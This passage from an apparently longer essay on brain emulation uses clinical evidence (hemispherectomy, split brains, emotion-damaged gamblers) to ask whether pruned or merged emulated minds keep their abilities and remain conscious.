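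Surgeons also don't remove healthy hemispheres. *Getting the best outcomes from epilepsy surgery* says they generally offer the operation only to people who have already lost useful movement in one hand, and that the patient's language has usually developed in the healthy hemisphere. *Adaptive Neuroplastic Responses in Early and Late Hemispherectomized Monkeys* warns that recovery can therefore look faster than it is. The healthy half may have taken over years earlier, while interference from the diseased half hid the change, so the patient seems to recover within weeks of surgery.

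The same paper notes that both infants and adults can recover after losing a hemisphere, but that recovery is greater when the loss is early. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory*, which argues that minds may not depend on brains in the usual way, objects that the operation is just as safe and effective in people over 18. That may be true of surgical risk and seizures, but age at surgery is a poor guide to when the brain began to adapt. Nine of Bauer's patients were 18 or older at surgery, one of them 49, but all nine had fallen ill by the age of ten.

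Even young children take years to recover. *Language after Hemispherotomy in Rasmussen Syndrome* (Varadkar and Tisdall, 2016) summarises a Paris study of six children who lost the use of the left hemisphere, which usually handles language, between the ages of four and eight. Their verbal comprehension took between 3 and 8.3 years to return to normal, and they remained weak at judging grammar, repeating words and producing statements. A contract lawyer with those weaknesses might understand a clause but draft it badly.

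The best evidence for Hanson's view is the case of a man who lost nearly all of his right hemisphere at 39. Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues (2022), in *Case Report*, describe how a stroke destroyed the hemisphere within days, leaving no time to adapt beforehand. He kept his language, could walk with a cane two years later, and went back to part-time work as a graphic designer after three. At 45 he was fully alert and spoke fluently. Most of his test results were in the low normal range, but he was clearly weak at recognising incomplete pictures. The links between networks in his remaining hemisphere were stronger than in healthy people, as they were in Kliemann's patients.

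One such recovery shows that it can happen in an adult but is little evidence of how often it does, and Fisher and colleagues note that outcomes after this kind of stroke vary widely. He was also lucky that his stroke was on the right. A similar stroke on the left would probably have taken most of his speech, which a lawyer needs more than the ability to recognize incomplete pictures.

Stronger links between networks may not be what helps these patients. Kliemann and colleagues saw hints that the people with the most cognitive difficulties had the strongest links, while those who had recovered best had more typical ones, but with six patients they drew no firm conclusion. The stronger links could compensate for lost tissue, or they could mean that networks that should work separately are interfering with each other.

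An emulation would have one advantage over any patient, because it could go through years of recovery quickly and at low cost. Suppose the lawyer loses half her brain and needs as long to relearn as the Paris children did. At a thousand times human speed, 3 to 8.3 years pass in about 26 to 73 hours. At half the original running cost, the retraining takes roughly 13,000 to 36,000 units, or a few per cent of the cost of a million hours' work by unpruned copies. The operator could also retrain a hundred copies in different ways and keep the best. However, recovery on this scale requires the brain to grow new connections, and the 2026 memo on emulation and the AI transition lists those slow changes among the things researchers understand least about the brain. An early emulation that couldn't grow connections would stay as disabled as it was right after the cut.

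### Why two kinds of savings may not multiply

Some people manage with one hemisphere and others with a shrunken brain, but a lawyer who could work after either reduction might not be able to work after both. If each reduction halves the hardware, doing both cuts it to a quarter. People who lose a hemisphere recover because the other one takes over some of its work, and a hemisphere that the operator has already shrunk has less room to do so. Suppose a job needs at least 40 per cent of the brain's capacity. Either reduction alone leaves 50 per cent, but doing both leaves only 25 per cent, and the lawyer can no longer do the job.

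Engineers face the same problem when they compress artificial neural networks. They can delete connections or store the strength of each connection less precisely, and either method alone may do little harm. But both rely partly on the same redundancy, so the savings don't combine perfectly. Suppose a hundred connections carry the same signal, each with its own random error. The errors partly cancel out, so the error of the average is a tenth of the error of a single connection. Deleting 75 of the connections doubles the error of the average, and so does keeping all hundred but storing them so roughly that each one's error doubles. Doing both makes the error four times as large. If the task can tolerate an error three times the original, the engineers can make either change but not both.

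Children show signs of such a limit. *Functional Resilience of the Neural Visual Recognition System Post-Pediatric Occipitotemporal Resection* studied people who had lost tissue used for visual recognition on one side of the brain. As a group, they were worse than controls at recognising faces and objects but not words, so a test of reading alone might have suggested that the missing tissue wasn't needed. Those who had lost tissue on the left were worse at visual recognition overall. The paper suggests that their right hemisphere had to take on reading in addition to its usual work, and that the extra load affected all their visual recognition.

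Evolution is another reason to doubt that brains contain a lot of useless tissue. Brains use a great deal of energy, and large heads make childbirth dangerous, so a simple change that saved tissue without losing anything useful would probably have spread long ago. The easy savings that remain probably sacrifice something our ancestors needed, though an employer might not need it. This argument is compatible with removing faculties that a desk job doesn't use, but it counts against expecting a lawyer to be unchanged after her whole brain is shrunk.

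### Better investors with worse lives

Brain damage sometimes improves performance. In *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion* (2005), Shiv, Loewenstein and colleagues gave people $20 and twenty chances to bet a dollar on a coin toss. Heads lost the dollar and tails paid $2.50, so each bet turned a dollar into $1.25 on average. The best policy was to bet every time, which carried only about a 13 per cent chance of ending up with less than $20.

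The researchers tested 15 patients with damage to areas involved in emotion, such as the amygdala and the orbitofrontal cortex. They compared these patients with 7 patients with damage elsewhere and 19 people with no brain damage. The table's last column gives the average each group could expect from a fair coin, given how often the group bet.

| Group | Rounds in which they bet | Bets after a loss | Average earned | Expected from a fair coin |
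|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to emotional areas | 83.7% | 85.2% | $25.70 | $24.19 |
| Damage elsewhere | 60.7% | 37.1% | $20.07 | $23.04 |
| No damage | 57.6% | 40.5% | $22.80 | $22.88 |

All three groups bet often at first. The undamaged people and the patients with damage elsewhere in the brain then became cautious, especially after losing, while the patients with damage to brain areas involved in emotion kept betting often. These patients clearly bet better, but luck exaggerated their lead. With average luck, they would have finished about $1.30 ahead of the undamaged group instead of $2.90, and $1.15 ahead of the other patients instead of $5.63.

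The same patients do badly at the Iowa Gambling Task, a card game. Players choose from several decks without knowing the odds, and the decks with the biggest wins lose money in the long run. Most people gradually learn to avoid those decks, but patients with damage to brain areas involved in emotion tend to keep choosing them. Shiv and colleagues point out that players in their own game knew the odds from the start, which may be why fear was only a hindrance. Continuing to bet after a loss made sense in that game because the bets were good.

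People face more bad bets outside the laboratory, and the odds are stated less often. In Discover's *Do Emotions Cloud Common Sense?*, Loewenstein said that taking risks in other situations can cost people their jobs and families. In the Stanford Graduate School of Business's article *Baba Shiv*, Shiv gives a similar warning about how such damage affects people's lives. Antonio Damasio, one of Shiv's co-authors, has described a patient who drove calmly across a patch of ice while other drivers braked in panic and skidded. The same man could spend nearly half an hour comparing two possible dates for his next appointment.

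An employer might get better results from a spur without fear if its task is to place bets with known odds for an hour, and the spur would not run long enough for the loss to harm its personal life. The trunk should keep the brain areas involved in fear, because it has to decide which jobs to take and whom to trust. Removing those areas from the spur would save little hardware because they are small, and turning them down for an hour would work just as well.

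### Cortex that sleeps while the patient is awake

People with only one hemisphere, people with no cerebellum and Shiv's patients can all hold conversations and describe what they see and feel. As far as anyone can tell, they are all conscious. The case of the man who lost his right hemisphere at 39 suggests that this holds even for people who lose the tissue as adults.

It is much less clear whether a hemisphere that surgeons have disconnected and left in the skull is conscious. It keeps its internal wiring, but it receives almost no signals from the eyes, the body or the rest of the brain, and it can't move any part of the body. Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, used scalp electrodes to record brain activity in ten children before and after this surgery. Surgeons had disconnected a whole hemisphere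 in seven of the children and a large part of one in the other three. The children were awake during the recordings.

The researchers measured how steeply the strength of the brain's electrical activity falls from slow rhythms to fast ones. The fall is steeper in deep sleep and under anaesthesia. After surgery it became steeper in the disconnected cortex of all ten children. Compared with recordings from 44 healthy children awake and asleep, the steepness in the disconnected cortex was between that of the two deepest stages of non-REM sleep. The cortex was still in this state up to three years after the operation.

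The other hemisphere still looked awake, although it had also lost its links to its neighbour. It had kept its links to structures beneath the cortex, such as the brainstem, which keeps the cortex awake, and the thalamus, which relays signals to it. Colombo and colleagues therefore think that the disconnected side slowed down mainly because it had lost input from these structures. Damage to the brainstem's activating systems produces similar slow waves. By the usual count, everything outside the cerebellum and the cortex holds only about 1 per cent of the brain's neurons. An operator who deleted these structures to save money would therefore save very little and could put the whole emulated lawyer to sleep.

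Slow waves do not prove that consciousness is absent, since people with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, have strong slow waves while awake and conscious. Colombo and colleagues also cite a survey in which people reported no experience in about 70 per cent of cases during the deepest non-REM sleep, but some experience in a sizeable minority. They conclude only that awareness in the disconnected cortex is probably absent or reduced.

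Brain scans are harder to interpret. Bauer and colleagues found that the default mode network, which is active during daydreaming and remembering, was still present in eight disconnected hemispheres, although its usual opposition to other networks was weaker. They regard the network as necessary but not sufficient for consciousness. An earlier study of two children, *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* (Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues, 2020), also found working networks, but with a pattern closer to that of minimally conscious patients. Colombo and colleagues point out that such networks can persist in coma and under general anaesthesia. The electrical recordings are therefore better evidence about whether the tissue is awake, although the tissue cannot report any experience.

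An emulation's operator, unlike a surgeon, could restore the disconnected cortex's missing input. Signals that imitate the brainstem and thalamus might keep half a cortex awake at little cost. An employer would have good reason to try this, because cortex in a state like deep sleep can't do work such as checking contracts. A piece of the lawyer's brain that had been woken and put to work would be in a very different state from these children's disconnected hemispheres, so the children's recordings would be no reason to assume that it felt nothing.

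## Merging copies back into one mind

After a thousand spurs of a lawyer have each checked an agreement, the client has a thousand marked-up documents, but the lawyer remembers none of the work. Merging would let her keep some or all of the spurs' experience. The simplest method is for each spur to leave her a note, and the most invasive is to connect the emulated brains while they are running. Methods that keep more of the experience generally require engineers to understand more about brains.

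| Method | What the trunk keeps | What disappears | What engineers must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each spur writes a report | Whatever the spur noticed and could put into words | Skills, impressions, anything the spur thought unimportant | Nothing about the brain |
| One copy carries on as the trunk | Everything that copy learned | Everything the other copies learned | How to copy and run a brain |
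| The trunk relives recorded hours | Something like each spur's experience | The spur's own thoughts, wherever the trunk thinks differently | How signals from the senses enter the brain |
| The operator transfers selected memories | The chosen memories, perhaps with some skills | Whatever the operator omits or damages | Which connections hold a memory, and how to write it into a different brain |
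| The operator links running brains | Potentially everything that each one knows | Privacy, and perhaps separate identity | How brain areas combine signals and learn from one another |

### Reports and relived hours

Suppose ten spurs work for an hour each, and each leaves a report that takes five minutes to read. The trunk can read all the reports in fifty minutes, while reliving the work would take her ten hours, plus extra rest. On a twelve-hour day, each waking hour costs two units, so reading the reports raises the cost of an hour's work from about 1 unit to 1.17, and reliving the work raises it to 3. A continuing worker costs 2 and remembers the hour anyway, so reliving everything is worthwhile only if the client can't wait for one person to do the jobs in turn. Reliving only the most instructive hour in every ten would bring the cost to 1.2.

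*Mind uploading and continuity* (2025), a blog post, suggests that reliving could work by having an operator record one copy's sensory signals and play them to another. This would take an enormous amount of data, and the recording would control what the trunk sees but not what she thinks. For example, if a spur became suspicious at clause nine and turned back to page two, a trunk who didn't share the suspicion would find herself looking at page two for no reason.

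A thousand reports would also take the trunk 83 hours to read, or about a week of twelve-hour days. She could have 100 more spurs each condense ten reports into one, and another ten spurs do the same with the results, leaving her fifty minutes of reading. But the final summaries would probably omit an oddity in one clause of one agreement.

### Moving memories between copies

Transferring a spur's memories to the trunk would be trivial if only one spur ran while the trunk stayed paused, but it would become difficult with two or more. With one spur, the operator would compare its final state with the saved state and copy every difference into the trunk, making the trunk identical to the spur.

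Brains learn by changing the strengths of connections, often across much of the network, and *Mind uploading and continuity* points out that each change is relative to the state the network was already in. As two copies diverge, the same change starts to have different effects in each. Adding or averaging the changes can also give the wrong result. If all ten spurs learn the same lesson and each strengthens a certain connection by one unit, adding their changes strengthens it by ten units, which is far too much. Averaging gives the correct one-unit change for that connection, but if only one spur noticed that a supplier was bankrupt, averaging leaves a tenth of the change that recorded it.

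An operator could avoid this by picking out the changes that make up a particular memory, but nobody knows how to do that. In The Transmitter's *Can neuroscientists decode memories solely from a map of synaptic connections?*, a panel discusses whether a wiring diagram could reveal memories at all. Carboncopies describes an eventual $100,000 grand prize for the first real demonstration of decoding a non-trivial memory from static brain data. An emulation's operator would have an easier task than the contestants, because comparing the spur before and after its hour would show exactly which connections had changed. But the changes that record the supplier's bankruptcy would still be mixed with those that record the spur's mood and the look of its desk.

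### Copies that have learned different jobs

Spurs that have been apart for an hour should be the easiest copies to merge, but they have also learned the least. Copies that spend a year in different jobs would gain far more from merging, but as Hanson objected in *Shulman On Superorgs*, there may be no easy way to combine what they have learned.

Suppose one copy of the lawyer spends a year on standard leases and learns to give each clause two minutes, while another works on company takeovers and learns to give each clause twenty. A merged lawyer who averaged the two habits and gave every clause eleven minutes would be slow with leases and careless with takeovers. To do both jobs well, she needs to adjust her pace to the type of agreement, a habit neither copy had any reason to form. She could learn it by practising on a mix of leases and takeovers, but that takes more hours and may weaken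 what she learned as a specialist.

An employer can also cheaply store both specialists instead of merging them, and run whichever one the job needs. Merging is worthwhile only if it produces something that two specialists who can talk to each other don't already provide.

### An artificial extension of the cortex

Some problems might need two people's knowledge in one head. In *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) give the example of a link between economics and physics that only someone with deep knowledge of both would notice. A physicist could explain the physics to an economist, but only if one of them already suspected that it was relevant. Sotala and Valpola therefore propose "coalescence", in which engineers connect brains much as nerve fibres connect the parts of a single brain. Eventually, whatever one mind can consciously recall, the others can too.

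Sotala and Valpola model merging on the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the brain's two hemispheres. After surgeons cut it to treat epilepsy, each hemisphere seems to have its own knowledge and attention, as if there were two minds. They describe merging as this operation in reverse.

They prefer not to connect two brains directly. Each person would first get an exocortex, an artificial extension of the cortex that exchanges signals with the rest of the brain. Once it had become part of that person's thinking, it could be connected to other people's exocortices. They expect a physical exocortex to arrive before full emulation. For emulations, the exocortex would be additional software, and connecting neurons in two different brains might be no different from connecting neurons within one.

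The proposal relies on three properties of the cortex:

- **Its areas all use roughly the same method of processing.** When experimenters rerouted signals from the eyes to the part of a young animal's brain that normally handles hearing, that part developed visual responses. An artificial area that used the same method might therefore learn to handle whatever signals it received.
- **Its areas settle on a shared subject by competition.** Each area mainly represents its own input. When the input fits several interpretations, signals from other areas favour one of them, so at any moment many areas tend to represent the same object. An exocortex that followed the same rule, with enough connections, could influence the brain's attention and be influenced by it.
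- **It can move information between areas.** Long-term memories form first in the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, and gradually become established in the cortex. Knowledge might spread into an exocortex in the same way.

The evidence for the first property is weaker in adults, since an adult who loses the area that handles colour can lose colour vision permanently. As evidence for the third property, Sotala and Valpola also cite Feuillet's report of a civil servant with hydrocephalus, but it is a doubtful example of cortex making up for lost tissue.

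Even if all three properties hold, merging takes time after the operator switches the link on, because each side has to learn what the other's signals mean. Sotala and Valpola expect this to take months or even years. Running two lawyers for a year costs about 17,500 units, which an employer might accept because the finished pair can be copied like any other emulation. People could also learn one standard interface, much as they learn a language, and then connect to strangers immediately.

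Copies of one person have an advantage in merging, since every neuron in one has a counterpart in the other. Hanson thinks ems could read the surface of each other's minds by putting matching brain areas into matching states. Sotala (2009), in *Individualistic upload societies realistic?*, adds that a method that works for two copies should soon work for the whole family, and that copies can trust each other as they trust themselves.

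### How much connection is enough

The corpus callosum has 200 to 250 million fibres, so Sotala and Valpola guessed that merging two minds would take at least millions of connections. The most useful recent evidence comes from epilepsy surgery. In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) tested three patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut and one, BT, who still had about a centimetre of it.

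In one test, the experimenter touched a finger on one of the patient's hands, out of sight, and the patient had to indicate the matching finger on the other hand. This requires the hemispheres to share information, because each one mainly controls the opposite hand. The three patients with complete cuts succeeded in 3 of 8, 4 of 30 and 0 of 3 trials. When they could answer with the same hand, they got 7 of 8, 26 of 26 and 3 of 4. BT got all ten right both ways and showed no sign of a split on any other test or in brain scans. *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* reports that such a remnant of the corpus callosum can support full integration between the hemispheres.

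This doesn't mean that a handful of connections would be enough. If the callosum is about seven centimetres long and its fibres are evenly spread, BT's remaining centimetre holds about 35 million of them. His hemispheres had worked together for 22 years before the operation, and had almost six years to reorganise between the operation and the tests. Michael Miller, one of the researchers, told Fernandez (2025, *New findings in split-brain science*) that he still wants to know whether there is a critical number of fibres. Two lawyers who have never shared a brain might need more connections than BT did, at least while they are learning to use the link.

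### Shared memory and shared consciousness

Two minds could share all their memories and still think separately. Sotala and Valpola believe that a direct link between brains would leave only one stream of conscious attention, because competing patterns of activity in one network suppress each other. Cutting the link would then produce two minds again, and neither could reach the knowledge stored in the other. Sotala and Valpola prefer an exocortex that keeps several streams of thought apart while all of them use and change the same set of connections. Each stream could then remember what the others had learned without feeling what they currently feel.

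Two people might also share sensations without merging their memories or personalities. Krista and Tatiana Hogan are conjoined twins whose brains are connected at the thalamus. *When Two Become One* (Zohny and Savulescu, 2024) describes how each can report what the other's eyes see, and how Krista reacts when Tatiana eats a food that Krista dislikes. It is hard to prove that they have the same experience rather than two similar ones, but they plainly have different tastes.

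Sharing a processor would not by itself let two emulations exchange information. A chip might switch between them thousands of times a second, and *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) treats as open Shiller's question of whether the resulting experiences would merge, blend or stay apart. But if no signal passes between the emulations, neither can remember or mention what happens to the other, so their behaviour would give no reason to think they had merged.

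### Signs that a merger has failed

The first problem would probably be conflicting memories. A lawyer who merged with ten spurs would remember spending the same hour at ten different desks, which she could get used to. It would be worse if one spur had concluded that the client accepts a term and another that the client refuses it.

In *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons*, Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2023) discuss ways to settle such conflicts. In their example, twenty linked robots look at a field of flowers. Sixteen judge that 50 per cent of the flowers are blue, and four judge that 70 per cent are. The system could adopt the majority view of 50 per cent, take a weighted average of 54 per cent, or give the two estimates probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Averaging works for proportions but not for events. If one spur remembers agreeing to a deadline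 in March and another spur remembers agreeing to one in July, averaging the two into May creates a false memory. It seems safer to keep both memories and label each with the copy it came from.

Lost skills are easier to detect, because the operator can give the merged lawyer the same leases and takeovers that the separate copies handled and compare the results. If she does badly, the operator can try again from copies saved before the merge, though each failure may leave a confused or damaged mind running until somebody notices.

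An operator could look for two centres of decision by adapting the tests that Bekir and colleagues used. They subtract the share of correct answers when information has to cross between hemispheres from the share when it doesn't. A score near zero means the hemispheres share information freely, and a score near one means they hardly share any. On the touch test, BT scores 0 and a patient called TJ scores 0.87, with 4 of 30 correct across hands and 26 of 26 within them. An operator could show a clause to one half of a merged lawyer and ask the other half about it.

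Asking the lawyer whether she feels like one person would be a much weaker test, because a merged lawyer might explain away her own divisions as sincerely as TJ did. TJ struggled to copy a pattern of blocks with her right hand and blamed her eyesight, then made most of the patterns quickly with her left.

A good score on tests of shared information would not show that both halves influence what the merged mind does. Zohny and Savulescu warn that one mind might be "locked out" while the other controls everything the merged pair says and does. The pair would still pass the tests if the dominant half could draw on everything the other half knows. The operator would also have to check whether the merged lawyer still acts on wishes that only one of the originals had.

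### One subject or several

Researchers still disagree about how many minds a split brain contains. In abstracts for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (2026), a symposium on split brains, Edward de Haan reports on two patients who could not compare objects on the left and right sides of their vision but could identify an object on either side and respond with either hand or in words. De Haan concludes that the operation divides perception but need not create two conscious agents. Miller found no such unified control in several of the newer German patients.

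At the same symposium, Christof Koch argued from integrated information theory, which ties a single experience to the system whose parts together have the greatest causal power. On this view, cutting a few more fibres at an exact point in the surgery turns one mind into two. Linking two brains should presumably turn two minds into one at an equally exact point. Schwitzgebel and Nelson think a sharp boundary is unlikely. They expect that if engineers connect two minds gradually, there will be a stage at which there is no definite answer to whether there is one mind or two.

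Koch regards BT and the fully split patients as support for the theory, but a gradual view also predicts one mind in BT and something closer to two in the others. Cases in between would be more informative. Bekir and colleagues mention an earlier patient, JKN, who may have kept a smaller remnant and was split on some tests but not others. JKN looks like a borderline case, but was probably tested within a year of surgery, before the brain had much time to adapt.

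For emulations, the number of persons might even depend on how many bodies the operator provides. *Self-Consciousness and "Split" Brains*, a post about a book, argues that a person must be able to distinguish themselves from others in a basic, immediate way. The two hemispheres of a split brain can't do this because they share a body. Two linked lawyers with one virtual body would be in the same position, but they could tell themselves apart if each had her own.

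If a spur were merged back into its trunk instead of deleted, somebody would remember its hour apart and could carry out its plans, so Parfit's Relation R would continue past the spur's last minute. Zohny and Savulescu add that a sudden merger could break the direct links between a person's earlier and later self, while a gradual one might preserve them. This difference should matter little for a spur that has been apart from its trunk for an hour, but a good deal for two people with separate lives. Sotala and Valpola ask whether forcing someone to merge would be murder, and whether the merged mind has to honour contracts that either original mind signed.

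### If merging stays costly or becomes cheap

If merging remains costly, employers will mostly store specialists, read reports and delete spurs. The economy would then consist of separate whole minds whose working hours nobody remembers, which is roughly what Hanson expects. But in *A Post-Em-Era Hint*, he suggests that ems might discover a better language for brain states, which would help them share thoughts and might lead to the era after theirs. He calls this a crude speculation based on a pattern in only three earlier eras.

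If merging becomes cheap, competition could push individuals into it. Sotala argues that brains work well partly because their parts exchange information so quickly, and that emulations who exchanged it just as quickly would outcompete those who stayed separate. Sotala and Valpola expect selection to favour minds that don't care about preserving their own identity. Such minds might trade memories as freely as bacteria trade genes, until only their goals distinguished them. This requires knowledge to be separable from values. If Hanson is right that the two are hard to separate, minds that traded memories would also pick up some of each other's values.

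The risk that a mind would join to sabotage the others would slow such mergers, and people who have promised to keep secrets would have to stay out. If two spurs of a lawyer had advised opposite sides of a deal, they could hardly merge without betraying both clients. Distance would also limit how large a fast mind could grow. A signal takes roughly a hundredth of a second to cross between the hemispheres of a human brain. For a mind running a thousand times faster, the same subjective delay lasts a hundred-thousandth of a second, in which light travels three kilometres. To keep that delay at a million times human speed, the whole mind would have to fit within three metres.

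The individuals in a merged mind might disappear, but the mind could be more integrated than any of them had been, because one plan could draw on everything they knew. A superorganism, whose members share aims without merging, would not gain this integration. The degree of integration depends on the mind's design. A mind with ten streams of thought might plan ten things at once and feel like ten people with an excellent shared memory.

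Merging could also reduce hardware costs. Ten separate copies of a lawyer need storage for ten sets of connections, all recording the same childhood and law degree. Ten streams of thought that shared one set would need only a little more storage than a single lawyer. An employer who linked two different specialists would have a similar reason to delete one version of any faculty they both had. If the specialists later wanted to separate, each might be unable to manage without the other.

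## Judging whether a reduced emulation is still conscious

An operator who prunes the contract lawyer can count the faults the lawyer finds in an hour, but can't measure whether she feels anything while finding them. Nobody has a "consciousness meter", as the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) puts it in *Mind Uploading*. For complete emulations, Chalmers has an argument that avoids this problem.

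### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers (1995) argues in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* that if one system is conscious, any other system with the same fine-grained functional organisation has exactly the same experiences, whatever it is made of. A system's functional organisation consists of its parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which those states depend on one another and on signals from outside. Chalmers divides the brain finely enough to determine everything it would do in any situation, which probably means down to single neurons.

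Suppose Chalmers is wrong, and a silicon copy of the lawyer's brain with the same organisation would feel nothing. A surgeon could turn her into that copy by replacing her neurons one at a time with chips that give the same outputs for the same inputs. The lawyer would therefore behave throughout as she would have without the surgery, and would keep saying that she sees and feels things. Yet her experience would have to disappear during the process, either suddenly or gradually.

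If a patient's consciousness disappeared all at once while a surgeon replaced her neurons one by one, a single neuron would make the difference between a rich mental life and none. The surgeon could then switch her experience on and off by swapping that neuron and its replacement. Chalmers points out that no known fundamental law of nature contains a jump like that.

If her experience faded, then halfway through the replacement she would admire the players' bright red uniforms at a basketball game while seeing only a tepid pink, and complain of a throbbing headache while feeling a slight twinge. She would reason as well as ever and yet be wrong about nearly everything she felt. Chalmers finds this much harder to believe than the alternative, that her experience never fades and the silicon copy is conscious too.

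She couldn't secretly notice the change, either. The philosopher John Searle imagined a patient who realises that he is going blind but hears his own voice calmly describing a red object. Chalmers replies that this would require a new belief, and that a brain whose parts are all doing what they did before could not form one.

Chalmers presents this as a plausibility argument and grants that opponents can reject it by accepting an implausible conclusion. In a companion argument, the surgeon gives the lawyer a silicon backup for part of her brain and a switch between the two. If silicon produced blue experiences where neurons produce red ones, each flip of the switch would change how the apple on her desk looks to her, without her noticing. Chalmers thinks this is absurd. Schwitzgebel (2010) disagrees in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, because introspection might miss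 a real change. This seems a fair objection, since the lawyer can check her experience only by using a brain that gives the same answer whichever way the switch is set.

The principle also doesn't guarantee that anyone can build a silicon copy. Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that it could be true even if only neurons and similar cells can have the required organisation. But if Chalmers is right and emulation is accurate enough, an ordinary spur is as conscious as the person it came from.

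### Why the argument doesn't cover pruning

Suppose the operator deletes the lawyer's neurons instead of replacing them. Each deletion removes a part and changes how every part that received its signals behaves. Feeding those parts an average signal instead softens the change, but that signal doesn't respond to anything, so the organisation is still different. Chalmers writes that if a new system fails to duplicate the original organisation, "the principle does not even come into play".

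The argument fails at several points. The lawyer's reports had to stay the same under exact replacement, but they may change under deletion, depending on what the operator removes. If the lawyer still says that the folder looks red, this shows only that the circuits producing the sentence still work.

It also isn't strange for experience to fade during pruning. Chalmers accepts that experience fades as people fall asleep, and that dogs have a poorer experience of colour than humans. Neither case troubles him, because the brain's abilities are reduced too. A drowsy person doesn't insist on being wide awake, and a dog can't tell apart the colours it doesn't experience. The pruned lawyer has also lost abilities, so her experience could have faded with them. It could even stop suddenly if the operator cut off the signals that keep her cortex awake.

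She might also be badly wrong about what she has lost. Some people with brain damage insist they can see when they almost certainly have no visual experience. Chalmers sets these cases aside because something has gone wrong with how the patients form beliefs, whereas the lawyer with silicon neurons thinks normally. Pruning could easily cause the same sort of damage, and an employer who tests only her legal work might never find out.

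None of this shows that a pruned lawyer is unconscious. By Chalmers's principle, if someone without a cerebellum is conscious, so is an emulation with the same organisation as that person's brain. This is why clinical cases can be evidence about emulations. The same reasoning covers mild tweaks, since people who take stimulants are conscious. But an operator who combines hundreds of small cuts will soon have a brain unlike any patient's, and perhaps one that couldn't keep a biological body alive.

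Replacing a faculty with ordinary software is harder to judge. Suppose an engineer swaps a whole brain region for a program that sends the rest of the brain exactly the signals it received before. The lawyer would again talk and act as usual. But while a single neuron is probably too small to contain a thought, a large region may be big enough. If part of her experience depended on what happened inside the region, a program that produced the same signals in a completely different way might leave that part out. Chalmers's principle doesn't settle this case, because the region's inner organisation has changed even though its outputs haven't.

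### What an operator could check

Asking the pruned lawyer what she feels may not tell the operator whether she is still conscious. She has spent decades calling things painful or beautiful, and may keep the habit after losing the feelings those words described. A copy that has lost the brain areas for producing language will say nothing about its feelings, but it may still have them, as people who lose their speech in a stroke do.

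A better test is to see whether her reports follow the states they describe. The operator could take a hundred copies, set the activity in their pain circuits to different levels, and ask each one how much it hurts. If the ratings rise with the activity, the copies are reporting something about themselves. If every copy answers "a little", the answer is probably a habit. Even a perfect match wouldn't prove that the copies feel anything, because a thermometer's reading also matches its temperature. Since the copies might be conscious, it would be kinder to run the test with a pleasant smell instead of pain.

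If the law protected copies that said they were suffering, a firm might have reason to look for a cut that stopped them from saying so. It might also make such a cut by accident, because a search that scores copies only on their contracted work does nothing to preserve honest answers about anything else.

The operator could also test a copy with a surprise, such as a page from a wedding speech slipped into agreement 412 or a fire alarm in the virtual office. A copy that notices, works out what has happened and changes its plans seems more likely to be conscious than one that goes on marking clauses. However, the brain can do a lot without awareness. According to *An open-access multi-site fMRI dataset for investigating conscious visual perception*, studies in the mid-twentieth century showed that some patients could perform tasks involving things they hadn't consciously seen or couldn't remember,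 including people with blindsight, who can respond to objects they say they can't see. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026), in *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, add that systems with very different internal designs can behave in similarly flexible ways. Failing the test also proves little, since someone who is half asleep copes badly with a fire alarm but can still feel pain.

The operator could also ask the lawyer at minute 50 about a clause she read at minute 10. If she remembers it, that shows only that the information was stored for forty minutes, which a notebook can also do. If she doesn't, she may still have experienced reading it, just as sedated patients can feel pain and then forget it. Memory is a better test of whether she is an integrated mind than of whether she is conscious. If something in clause nine makes her suspicious and she rereads page two half an hour later because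 of it, her perception, memory and planning are evidently working together.

Finally, the operator could ignore her behaviour and look at which brain systems are still running. Checking whether her cortex is awake or producing the slow waves of deep sleep would be useful, for instance. To learn more than that, the operator would need to know which systems consciousness requires, and researchers don't agree. PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* mentions a 2022 review that listed 22 theories based on the biology of the brain, and a broader 2024 count that found more than 200.

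### A contest between two theories

Two of the best-known theories give an operator conflicting advice. On global neuronal workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it across a wide network, in which the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, is especially important. On integrated information theory, which Koch applied to split brains, the network that matters most for consciousness is probably towards the back of the cortex. Deleting the lawyer's prefrontal cortex would therefore be disastrous for her consciousness on the workspace theory but might do it little harm on integrated information theory. (Leading supporters of integrated information theory also deny that a program on an ordinary computer could be conscious, because they look at the physical chip and not at the program. If they are right, it makes no difference what the operator deletes.)

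The Cogitate Consortium compared the two theories directly in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025), published in Nature. Supporters of both theories and neutral researchers agreed in advance on the predictions and on what would count as failure. Neutral teams then tested 256 people: 120 in MRI scanners, 102 with magnetic sensors around their heads, and 34 epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls.

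The participants looked at faces, objects, letters and made-up letters, shown facing forwards, left or right for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They had to respond only to a few targets, so the researchers could study what the brain does when someone sees a picture clearly but doesn't need to respond to it.

| Question | Workspace theory's prediction | Integrated information theory's prediction | Result |
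|---|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity show what the person sees? | The prefrontal cortex, among other areas | Mainly the back of the cortex | Both areas distinguished faces from objects, but only the back reliably showed which way a face was turned |
| What happens while the picture stays on the screen? | The prefrontal cortex responds briefly when it appears and again when it disappears | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture | The prefrontal cortex responded when it appeared but not when it disappeared; 25 of 657 electrodes at the back tracked its duration |
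| Which areas synchronise? | The prefrontal cortex and areas specialised for that kind of picture, briefly | Areas within the back of the cortex, for as long as the picture lasts | No lasting synchrony at the back; the planned measure didn't support either theory, but an exploratory one linked the prefrontal cortex to the specialised areas |

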